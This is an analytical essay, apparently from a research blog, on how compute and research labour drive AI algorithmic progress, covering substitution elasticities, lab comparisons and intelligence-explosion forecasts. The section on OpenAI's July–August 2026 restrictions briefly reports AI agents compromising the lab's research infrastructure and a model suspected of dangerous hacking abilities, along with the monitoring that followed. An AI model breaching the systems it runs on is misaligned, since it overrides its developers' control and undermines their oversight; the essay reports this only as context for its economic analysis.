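The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent s measures how quickly a design improves with more compute. It was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows how the Transformer's advantage grows:

gain ∝ compute^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093) ≈ compute^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the gain about 1.9 times as large. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9x at a fairly high loss to 29x at a lower one. It reaches 352x when extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of leading models in 2023. The improvements made to Transformers since 2017 hardly changed the exponent, so their combined gain stays about the same at every size.

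The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between parameters and text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on more parameters. The Chinchilla study, published by DeepMind in 2022, found that the amount of text should grow as fast as the number of parameters. The two recipes give similar results within the range Kaplan and colleagues tested but different results in larger runs, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching gave a 3.7x gain at 2023 scale. The 2020 recommendation misled the field, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original experiments.

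Multiplying the two scale-dependent gains, from the Transformer and the change in scaling recipe, by about 2.6x for everything else gives a total of roughly 3,360x, about 6.5 times smaller than the published 22,000x. On a log scale, the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the 3,360x, and the two scale-dependent gains together account for 88 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as progress of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier, compared with the usual estimate of about 3x.

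The 3,360x figure depends on a very long extrapolation. By a rough calculation, the largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, and the leading models of 2023 used around 60,000 times as much. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent could lower the total to 485x or raise it to almost 36,000x. Researchers have also spent much longer learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments also leave out changes in training data, which may account for most recent progress. We can be fairly confident that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much less certain how large it is at the frontier.

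If the finding is right, some measured algorithmic progress requires no discovery. A lab that invented nothing after adopting the Transformer would look more and more efficient relative to an LSTM as it trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models gains about 63 per cent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to ordinary Transformers. Measured algorithmic progress could therefore keep pace with labs' compute even if their extra experiments produced no improvements.

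### Whether labs found what they were looking for

Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. In an appendix, they compare the usual assumption with an extreme alternative:

usual assumption: capability = A × T

alternative: capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 10 and researchers raise A from 10 to 100. Capability rises from 100 to 1,000 on the usual assumption, but stays at 100 on the alternative because the better algorithms need more compute than the lab has. If the alternative were correct, progress would eventually stop once compute stopped growing, however good the new ideas were.

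But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that labs may have found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up, which would be an example of directed technical change. A lab that expects to train a model ten times as large next year will look for methods that work at that size. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have no reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. They might instead find ways to get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

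This explanation is more plausible because researchers mostly chose to study methods that large, well-known models use. A trick that helped a model with 50 million parameters but not one with 400 billion would not have been part of Llama 3, so Barnett would not have counted it. He also says that scarce compute might push researchers towards innovations that need less of it to develop and suit smaller systems.

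Some evidence suggests that deliberate work on small models leads to faster improvement. The training time needed to match GPT-2's loss has fallen about 2.5x a year since 2019, faster than the 1.5x a year that Gundlach and colleagues' results imply for small-scale training. The comparison is loose, because GPT-2 was much larger than the models in their experiments and the fall in training time may include gains from better data. Nobody has tested what a well-funded lab could achieve if small, efficient models were its main goal, so it is too early to assume that the historical pattern will always hold.

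### Discovering, validating and benefiting

The Transformer shows how different the three amounts of compute can be. All the experiments in the original paper would cost about $90 today, but in 2017 they were a realistic enough test to show that the Transformer competed with the best systems. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the larger of the two main Transformers took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train and translated about as well as a combination of several rival models that took 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The estimated gain of 352x appears only in a training run with about 300 times as much compute as all the paper's experiments combined.

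Barnett mostly measured the compute used for discovery, which is why his figures are so low. Gundlach and colleagues mostly measured how much a lab benefits from a method at different scales. Sanderson and colleagues define a compute-dependent advance by the scale at which researchers validate it and get its main benefits, though they say researchers may first identify it in small experiments. So calling an advance compute-dependent doesn't mean that a lab needs a lot of compute to come up with the idea or to see that it is promising.

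Small experiments can reveal that a method will improve with scale if researchers compare several sizes. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper improvement with models of under 30 million parameters, and their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. But they already knew what they were looking for. A lab testing a new design at a single small size could easily miss this kind of improvement, since in earlier work on speech models, LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scales. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation was also uncertain, so a lab would want larger tests before risking an expensive training run on a new method.

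Checking whether small-scale improvements hold at larger scales probably uses most of the experiment compute. Jeff Dean has described how Google's researchers take ideas that work at small scale, try them at medium scale and move the survivors into larger experiments. Suppose a lab tests 1,000 ideas, each with a ten-thousandth of the compute of its final run, then 100 of them with a hundredth each, then 30 with a tenth each. The three rounds use 0.1, 1 and 3 times the compute of the final run, or 4.1 times in total. Doubling the number of ideas in the first round would take only about 2 per cent more experiment compute, while doubling the number in the last round would take about 73 per cent more.

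This would explain why researchers at a lab with plenty of chips for small experiments still compete for more. It is also why some economic models treat near-frontier experiments as the input that matters. How much extra compute speeds up research depends on how often small tests are wrong. If the ranking of ideas at a hundredth of full size were almost always right, the lab could skip most of the 30 large tests. At Yandex, the gains that rewritten training text showed in small tests faded in larger ones, which suggests that labs can't skip them all.

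The distinction also helps explain why people disagree about export controls. Barnett expects them to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, while Josephson expects them to slow it by making the most important methods harder to discover and validate. A country with limited compute could probably still discover many good ideas and copy others that richer labs had validated, but it would have more trouble benefiting from them. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a lab limited to a ten-thousandth of a rival's training compute would get only about a thirteenth of the rival's efficiency gain from switching to Transformers.

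## How far more researchers can make up for less compute

A lab that can't get more chips may still be able to hire more researchers, who could make up for some of the missing compute by designing better experiments and learning more from each one. Economists have long studied the same trade-off between workers and machines in factories, and some have now applied their equations to AI labs.

### An equation for algorithmic progress

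Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from a standard equation in the economics of research:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

- A is the quality of a lab's algorithms. If A doubles, the lab needs half as much compute for the same result.
- K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and F is the research effort they produce together.
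- θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.
- φ determines whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder.
- λ is 1 or less, and determines how much researchers lose by working in parallel.

Ideas get harder to find when φ is below 1, because the same effort brings smaller and smaller percentage gains. At φ = 0, a team that takes one year to double the efficiency of its algorithms needs two years for the next doubling and four for the one after that.

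Economists call λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses the term. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

### Substitutes and complements

Whitfill and Wu combine compute and labour with a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity production function:

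F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If chips become 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that minimises the cost of its research will use about σ per cent more chips per researcher.

The table shows what σ means for a lab that can add researchers but not chips. It gives compute and labour equal weight and measures both relative to what the lab has now.

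| σ | Research effort with 10x the researchers | With 100x | Researchers needed to make up for losing half the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | 1.7x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 2x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x | No number is enough |
| 0 | 1x | 1x | No number is enough |

When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a lab can keep raising its research effort just by hiring. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), the simple version from earlier sections. Hiring can still raise research effort without limit, but each extra researcher adds less than the last. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed supply of chips caps research effort however many people the lab hires. At 0, the lab needs chips and researchers in a fixed ratio, so extra researchers add nothing without extra chips.

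None of these values can be right for every mix of chips and people. At σ = 2, a lab with no chips would still produce a quarter of its present research effort, which is hard to believe because researchers have to train models to find out what works.

The compute exponent also depends on σ. When σ is 1, the exponent is always γ, but otherwise it changes with the ratio of compute to researchers. Suppose the exponent is 0.5 today and a lab gets ten times as many chips with the same staff. At σ = 0.5, the exponent falls to about 0.09, because the lab is now short of people. At σ = 2, it rises to about 0.76. An exponent measured today may therefore be far off after compute has grown a hundredfold.

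### Estimates from four labs

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how labs responded as chips became cheaper and researchers more expensive. If labs minimise their costs, the formula implies:

ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

If wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, labs would use about three times as much compute per researcher at σ = 0.5, and a hundred times as much at σ = 2.

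Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, though the periods they list add up to only 25. Compute per researcher rose much faster than relative prices did, which gave an estimate of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). On this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes.

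They then repeated the exercise on the assumption that researchers need near-frontier experiments rather than compute as such. The number of these that a lab can run is:

E = x × experiment compute ÷ training compute

Here x is the factor by which researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. If a test with a thousandth of the compute of a full training run is reliable, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

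The two results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much arithmetic each year but the largest training runs use 5 times as much, an experiment a tenth the size of the largest run costs almost four times as much as it did the year before. Meanwhile, labs devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. If the input is compute, which got cheaper, that growing share is what we would expect if the input could replace researchers. But if the input is near-frontier experiments, which got more expensive, it is what we would expect if labs couldn't do without them.

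| Sample or method | σ with total experiment compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wage levels to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The estimate of 0.89 in the first column is below 1, which makes compute and labour mild complements. Whitfill and Wu therefore overstate the agreement when they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it is also consistent with complements.

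They don't commit to either version. The simple version is supported by somewhat better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed enormously.

### The missing data on experiments

The main weakness of both estimates is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute. They took each lab's training compute from a public database of models and assumed that experiment compute was always a third of it, a ratio taken from OpenAI's investor documents for 2024.

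That is probably far too low. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year, so much of what the documents called "training" must have gone to other things. Experiments and other development may have used up to nine times as much compute as final runs, rather than a third as much. The dollar figures don't fit either. By this method, OpenAI used about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for research in 2023 and 2024 together, which would cost only around $30 million at $2 per chip-hour.

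If experiments always took nine times as much compute as final runs, every value of K would be too low by the same factor, and the estimate of σ would stay the same. But the ratio has probably changed. At the Allen Institute for AI, development took a much larger share of the compute for Olmo 3 than for earlier models. If the ratio rose similarly at the four labs, their compute per researcher grew even faster than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and the first estimate of σ should be higher than 2.58.

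The second estimate has a more basic problem. Experiment compute is always a third of training compute in these data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. The estimate of about zero therefore comes entirely from how headcount moved with wages, chip prices and the size of training runs. The equation explains 98 per cent of the variation in the data, but this is less impressive than it looks because training compute appears on both sides.

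Other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include product and operations staff. Wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018 come from financial statements, but most of the others come from sources such as job postings and salary websites. The method also treats all researchers as equally good and assumes that labs divide their budgets well, which they may not do when racing each other for chips. I would therefore not put much weight on either number.

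Comparing them is more useful, because it shows how much the answer depends on whether researchers need near-frontier experiments or can learn enough from small ones.

### How soon a shortage of chips would matter

The value of σ matters most if labour grows enormously while compute stays fixed, as might happen if AI systems took over research. Epoch AI had argued that compute could then become a tight limit, citing a study of American manufacturing that put σ at 0.7. Tom Davidson disagreed in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would make the limit much looser. The table shows the speed of research with fixed compute and equal weights on labour and compute.

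| Research labour | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.8x | 2.4x |
| 100x | 10x | 6x | 3.9x |
| 1,000x | 32x | 10x | 4.9x |
| 100,000x | 316x | 20x | 5.5x |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32x | 5.7x |

Davidson argues that σ makes little difference within his range until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude, so a shortage of compute would matter only late in the process. That seems right for the first hundredfold increase in labour. But with 1,000 times as much labour, research would already be three times as fast with σ at 1 as with σ at 0.83.

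He gives several reasons for expecting a higher σ than in manufacturing. Most estimates for other industries measure what happens within a year or so, before companies have reorganised around their new mix of workers and machines. Longer studies tend to find values closer to 1. The ratio of labour to capital in these studies often varies only about twofold, so they are weak evidence about a thousandfold change. They also measure the effect of more workers, not better or faster ones.

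Better researchers could make up for a large shortage of compute, if a small survey is even roughly right. For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25x. With a compute exponent of 0.5, a lab would need about 39 times as many chips to get the same speedup from compute alone. The eight were friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland and were guessing.

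Davidson also points out that better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. If training efficiency doubles, the lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. This doesn't help if researchers need near-frontier experiments and the lab uses the same improvement to train a more capable model. Davidson replies, as he did to Sanderson and colleagues, that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller tests, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though near-frontier experiments have become rarer worldwide.

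The second reply is weaker than it looks. The leading labs have acquired a growing share of the world's compute, so each may have been able to run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Estimates of algorithmic progress are also too uncertain to rule out a moderate slowdown.

Another of his reasons is that a low σ implies limits on the speed-up that he finds implausible. He doubts that the limit with unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers would be below 10x, and is somewhat sceptical of anything below 30x. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and others have guessed lower. The five current and former lab employees who considered 900 times as much thinking gave estimates from about 1.5x to 20x for the speed-up in overall progress. With equal weights, 1.5x corresponds to a σ of about 0.37 and 20x to about 0.94, though their scenario also let compute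 keep growing.

Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. So he takes the limit from compute seriously, even though he expects it to come late.

### What past growth implies

The growth of AI research since AlexNet in 2012 is another argument against a low σ. Compute for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude, and the labour devoted to frontier research by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard limit at some point.

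Suppose σ is 0.71 and compute and labour matter equally today. If compute has grown 100,000 times as much as labour since 2012, the formula implies that the exponent on labour was only about 0.01 then. Having ten times as many researchers would have added almost nothing to progress, which is hard to reconcile with how much AlexNet's designers achieved on two GPUs. If the two inputs had instead mattered equally in 2012, extra chips would add almost nothing now, and labs would have little reason to spend so much on them.

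This is a good argument against treating total compute as a strong complement to labour. It is much weaker against the version that counts near-frontier experiments, because training runs have grown along with labs' compute, so the number of these experiments has changed far less. If that number stayed the same while useful labour grew tenfold, a σ of 0.71 would raise the exponent on experiments from 0.5 to about 0.72. Experiments would have become scarcer relative to people, but more people would still help, which is roughly what researchers at the labs describe.

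### The compute exponents in use

For small changes, forecasters can use a compute exponent directly instead of σ. The lowest exponent in common use is 0.2, which Douglas and Verstyuk took from American payroll data.

The forecast behind AI 2027 implies an exponent on compute of about 0.43. Kokotajlo and Lifland started with an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median guess was that they would work at 0.6 times their present speed with a tenth of their compute. Frontier researchers probably depend more on compute, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 and extrapolated to 22 per cent of normal speed with a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers who worked 30 times as fast would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their work, so they would make progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). An exponent of 0.43 gives the same result.

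The poll answers alone imply exponents below 0.43. A fall to 0.6x with a tenth of the compute implies 0.22, so about half of the 0.43 comes from the forecasters' adjustment. They had a good reason to adjust, but the size of the adjustment was a guess. For ten times as much compute, the six people polled gave a median speed-up of only 1.18x, which implies an exponent of 0.07. In a Twitter poll of 185 people, the median answer to the same question was between 1.2x and 2x, which implies 0.08 to 0.3.

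An exponent of 0.5 is a convenient assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) both use it in models of how fast labs should advance. With this value, a lab needs four times as much research compute to double its speed.

The highest of the four estimates, about two thirds, is based on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. Compute was 59 per cent of that total. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of R&D costs, raises compute's share to about 75 per cent, and two thirds is the midpoint of the two figures. Like other estimates based on spending, it equals the exponent only if OpenAI divided its budget optimally.

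None of these figures comes from watching what researchers achieve with different amounts of compute, which is why Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials.

### What tripling experiment compute would do

If a lab triples its experiment compute once, keeps the same researchers and loses no efficiency by running work in parallel (λ = 1), its research speeds up by a factor of 3 raised to the power of the compute exponent.

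How long the benefit lasts depends on the return to research:

return to research = λ ÷ (1 − φ)

The return to research effort is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve if a lab permanently raises its research effort by 1 per cent above what it would otherwise have been. If ideas get harder to find, a lab that puts in extra effort makes discoveries earlier but also faces harder problems sooner. The table assumes a return of one and normal progress of 3x a year.

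| Compute exponent | Speed of research just after tripling | Lasting gain, in years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25x | 0.2 |
| 0.43 | 1.6x | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.7x | 0.5 |
| 0.67 | 2.1x | 0.67 |

With an exponent of 0.5, the lab at first progresses 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. The speedup shrinks to about 1.16x after a year and 1.05x after two. By then the lab is almost half a year ahead of where it would have been, and it keeps that lead.

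A return of about one fits some rough figures for OpenAI since late 2022. Its compute spending grew about 3.7x a year and its staff about 2.3x. With an exponent of two thirds on compute, research effort grew about 3.2x a year, slightly faster than the usual estimate of 3x for algorithmic progress. This calculation leaves out ideas OpenAI got from other labs and universities. If algorithms instead improved 10x a year, the return would be about two. The lasting gain measured in years would hardly change, though, because each year of normal progress would also be worth more.

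The results are less encouraging under the near-frontier model. If the lab also triples the size of its training runs, it can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, so algorithmic research doesn't speed up, though the larger run still produces a better model. If training runs only double in size, the lab can run 50% more experiments, which gives an initial speed-up of about 1.2x with an exponent of 0.5. The lab could get the full benefit by keeping its training runs the same size, but only if it had enough people to use the extra experiments. If σ were close to zero and the lab were already short of people, even keeping training runs the same size wouldn't speed up research.

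Labs don't triple their compute once and stop, however. They keep buying more, and when σ is 1, steady growth gives:

growth of A = return to research × (a × growth of compute + (1 − a) × growth of labour)

Here a is the compute exponent, and the growth rates are continuous (the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple). With the OpenAI figures, compute growth of 3.7x a year and staff growth of 2.3x sustain algorithmic progress of 3x a year. The lab needs much more compute each year just to keep up that pace, because the remaining ideas keep getting harder. To raise the pace to 4x with the same staff growth, it would have to grow its compute about 5.7x a year. If compute stopped growing while staff kept growing at 2.3x a year, progress would eventually slow to about 1.3x a year.

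This result depends on ideas getting harder to find. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compute doubles every six months and research capacity every year, but research also becomes more productive as models improve, so progress accelerates. If ideas get harder to find, steady growth in compute can keep progress at the same rate without speeding it up. In that case, if algorithmic progress stayed at 3x a year while labs multiplied their chips, that would not show the chips were wasted, because progress might have slowed without them.

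## What happened when labs gained or lost compute

Since 2024 the best AI models have improved at an almost constant rate, while the compute held by the labs that build them has grown several-fold. The labs may have needed all of that compute to maintain this rate, or it may have made no difference. Comparing labs, or observing one that loses some of its compute, could in principle show which is true.

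### Steady progress on fast-growing compute

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 3.7x in 2024 and 4.5x in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that during 2025, Anthropic's capacity grew from about 209,000 to 1.19 million H100 equivalents, and Google DeepMind's from about 420,000 to 1.58 million. Epoch's 2024 figure for DeepMind depends on a guess about how Google divides its chips. Staff numbers at frontier labs grew about 2–3x a year between 2023 and 2025, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

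Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. From September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, to June 2026, the best score rose almost linearly, by about 14 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that a tenfold increase in training compute raises the score by about 15 points, so a lab with unchanged methods would need about 8.6 times as much training compute each year to gain 14 points. The yearly gain reflects larger training runs as well as better algorithms and data.

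If compute sustains progress, the last section's growth equation predicts a steady rate. With a compute exponent of 0.5 and a return to research of one, compute growth of 3.7x a year and staff growth of 2.3x sustain algorithmic progress of about 2.9x a year. But if compute contributes nothing and the return is 1.3, staff growth alone sustains almost the same rate. If compute stopped growing while labs kept hiring, progress would eventually slow to 1.5x a year in the first case and stay the same in the second. No leading lab has stopped adding compute for long enough to test this.

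The rise in OpenAI's compute growth from 3.7x to 4.5x is too small to show whether more compute speeds up algorithmic progress. With an exponent of 0.5, it would eventually add about 0.6 points a year to the index, while Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for a single leading model is typically three to six points wide.

The pace did change once, from about 8 index points a year before April 2024 to about 15 points a year afterwards, according to an earlier analysis by Epoch AI. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and labs' growing use of reinforcement learning. More compute may have helped researchers develop these methods, or the methods may have come from good ideas that needed little compute. Part of the rise came from using more compute to answer each question.

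### Comparing labs

The table compares each lab's total compute with the best score any of its models had reached.

| Lab | Compute at the end of 2025 (OpenAI = 100) | Best score by the end of 2025 | Best score by mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 91 | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 68 | 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
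| Meta | 57 | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 155.2 (Muse Spark 1.2) |
| SpaceXAI | 35 | 146.9 (Grok 4) | 156.2 (Grok 4.6) |

At the end of 2025, the labs with more compute had the better models, except that Meta was well behind SpaceXAI. By the following August, Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI. Its 0.8-point lead means little, since the ranges for the two models overlap almost completely. Google had nearly as much compute as OpenAI but was 4.6 points behind, or about four months of progress at the frontier. Google's best score came from a model in Flash, its smaller and cheaper line, so the score may understate how good the company's methods are.

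Anthropic caught up despite having less compute, though how much less is unclear. Its cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, about 42 per cent of OpenAI's, but according to OpenAI's memo to investors, Anthropic's electrical capacity at the end of the year was about three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which Amazon and Google designed.

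The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic was probably smaller in research compute than in total compute. OpenAI used about half its compute for R&D in 2025, or roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents at the end of the year. Anthropic used most of its compute for R&D, so its R&D compute could have been anywhere from about 600,000 H100 equivalents to nearly as much as OpenAI's. Over the whole year, though, Anthropic's entire cloud bill was smaller than the $8–9 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute. The end-of-2025 figures also exclude the capacity Anthropic added in 2026, before and after it released Claude Fable 5.

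Anthropic probably got more out of its research compute than OpenAI did. Its researchers may have had better taste, or it may have focused more on skills that benchmarks measure, such as coding. This shows that compute isn't the only thing that matters, which few people dispute, but we can't tell from it how much better Anthropic would have done with more compute.

Meta's experience is stronger evidence that compute isn't enough. In late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and used it for Llama 4. The best Llama 4 model in Epoch AI's data scored 133.0 in April 2025, about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which came out four months earlier after a final training run on 2,048 H800s. Meta then hired heavily, including through a $15 billion deal to bring in Scale AI's chief executive. Its next flagship, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 in April 2026, a gain of almost 20 points in a year. This fits the view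 that talent determines the pace of progress, but Meta was also adding compute and could copy what its rivals had learned about reasoning models. Labs that are behind can improve quickly through such copying alone. Moonshot presumably has much less compute than any of the five, but its Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, slightly above the best models from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.

Even much better data on compute might not show whether having less of it slows a lab's research, because large differences in compute imply fairly small differences in scores. Suppose two labs are alike except that one has 35 per cent of the other's compute, as SpaceXAI had of OpenAI's, and trains proportionately smaller models. The smaller training runs alone would put it about 7 points behind. If less compute also slowed its research, with an exponent of 0.5 and a return of one, it would be about 10 points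 behind. Grok 4 was 8 points behind OpenAI's best model at the end of 2025, but only 3 points behind GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month after Grok 4. If the smaller lab had Anthropic's compute instead of SpaceXAI's, the two predictions would be 2.5 and 3.7 points, a difference too small to measure.

Labs also benefit from each other's discoveries, which the example leaves out. Ideas spread through papers, through people who change jobs and through training on rivals' outputs, so a lab with little compute benefits from experiments that others paid for. This makes research compute look less important to the field as a whole than it is. Good models also help a lab get more compute, which makes compute look more important than it is. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Anthropic's revenue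 more than tripled in early 2026, and its compute grew partly because its models were already good.

Another problem with the scores is that they depend on which models labs choose to release and at what size. OpenAI's Pro models also score higher than its standard ones partly because they use more compute on each answer. The standard GPT-5.2 scored 153.3, almost 2 points less than the Pro version.

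### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

A sudden loss of compute at one lab is a better test, especially if the cause is unrelated to how well its research is going. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with tight restrictions. OpenAI reports that compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reconfigured their work to meet the restrictions. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the reinforcement learning compute still used for the Astra class went to testing safety and security improvements.

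The July restrictions took up researchers' time as well as chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes substantial engineering work and "great cost and delays to frontier research". If output fell, it would be hard to tell how much of the loss came from having less compute and how much from researchers rebuilding their experiments instead of thinking of new ones.

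The second round of restrictions came closer to changing only where researchers could use their chips. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, and required all work on it to move to more secure systems. This led to the shift described earlier, in which Astra-class models lost a further 59.2 per cent of their chips in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of that loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips beforehand, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

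The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes these figures as a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves at a company that wanted it to work. For research, the two versions of the compute view imply different effects. Assuming an exponent of 0.5, a 2 per cent loss should reduce research effort by about 1 per cent if total experiment compute matters. If near-frontier experiments matter, and most of OpenAI's were on Astra-class models, a 59 per cent loss should reduce it by about 36 per cent. A reduction that large should be visible inside the company even if it lasted only a few weeks.

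OpenAI has not published a measure of research output that could show whether the restrictions did harm. The closest measure is the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August. That record does not establish that the restrictions did little harm, because growth in compute and agent use could have hidden a loss.

The restrictions may even have raised the average number of experiments per active experimenter. A researcher who can't run one large Astra experiment may run ten small ones on the same chips, which counts as ten times as many experiments even if the company learns less from them. People whose work stopped altogether may also have dropped out of the count of active experimenters, which would raise the average.

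OpenAI's description suggests that it did lose something, though it had reasons to stress the loss because it wanted to show that it took the risks seriously. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to the new systems. If waiting time sets the pace of research, a delay to the largest run matters more than the number of idle chips, because researchers can't learn from a run that hasn't started. The published data on experiments end in August, but any improvement that researchers failed to find that month would probably be missing from models trained much later.

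OpenAI now monitors reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools on its more capable models, and this monitoring will continue after the pause. It takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, that would leave room for about 17 per cent less of the monitored work. If research effort scales with compute to the power of 0.5, it would fall by about 9 per cent in the affected areas, though growth in compute could hide that loss within a couple of months.

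OpenAI could run a better test with data it probably already has. It could compare teams that depended on Astra with teams that didn't, before and after 7 August, by counting how many of each group's improvements later went into a core training run. But the teams that didn't depend on Astra received extra chips, so the comparison would show the effect of moving compute between teams and could exaggerate the effect of losing it.

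### What a slowdown in compute would do

Growth in labs' compute will probably slow eventually. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's R&D compute grew at a fairly steady rate.

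Their model makes the time horizon depend on effective compute, and makes algorithmic progress depend on experiment compute alone. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then:

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + return to research) × growth of R&D compute

Here e is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent and methods stay the same. The 1 in the brackets represents the direct effect of larger training runs, and the return to research represents the effect of better algorithms. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon eventually halves too.

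To check whether e is roughly constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. On logarithmic scales, a straight line with an e of about 0.45 fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, though the largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted. Most of the models' time horizons were estimated from scores on other benchmarks, and METR's tests of the Llama models were less careful than usual.

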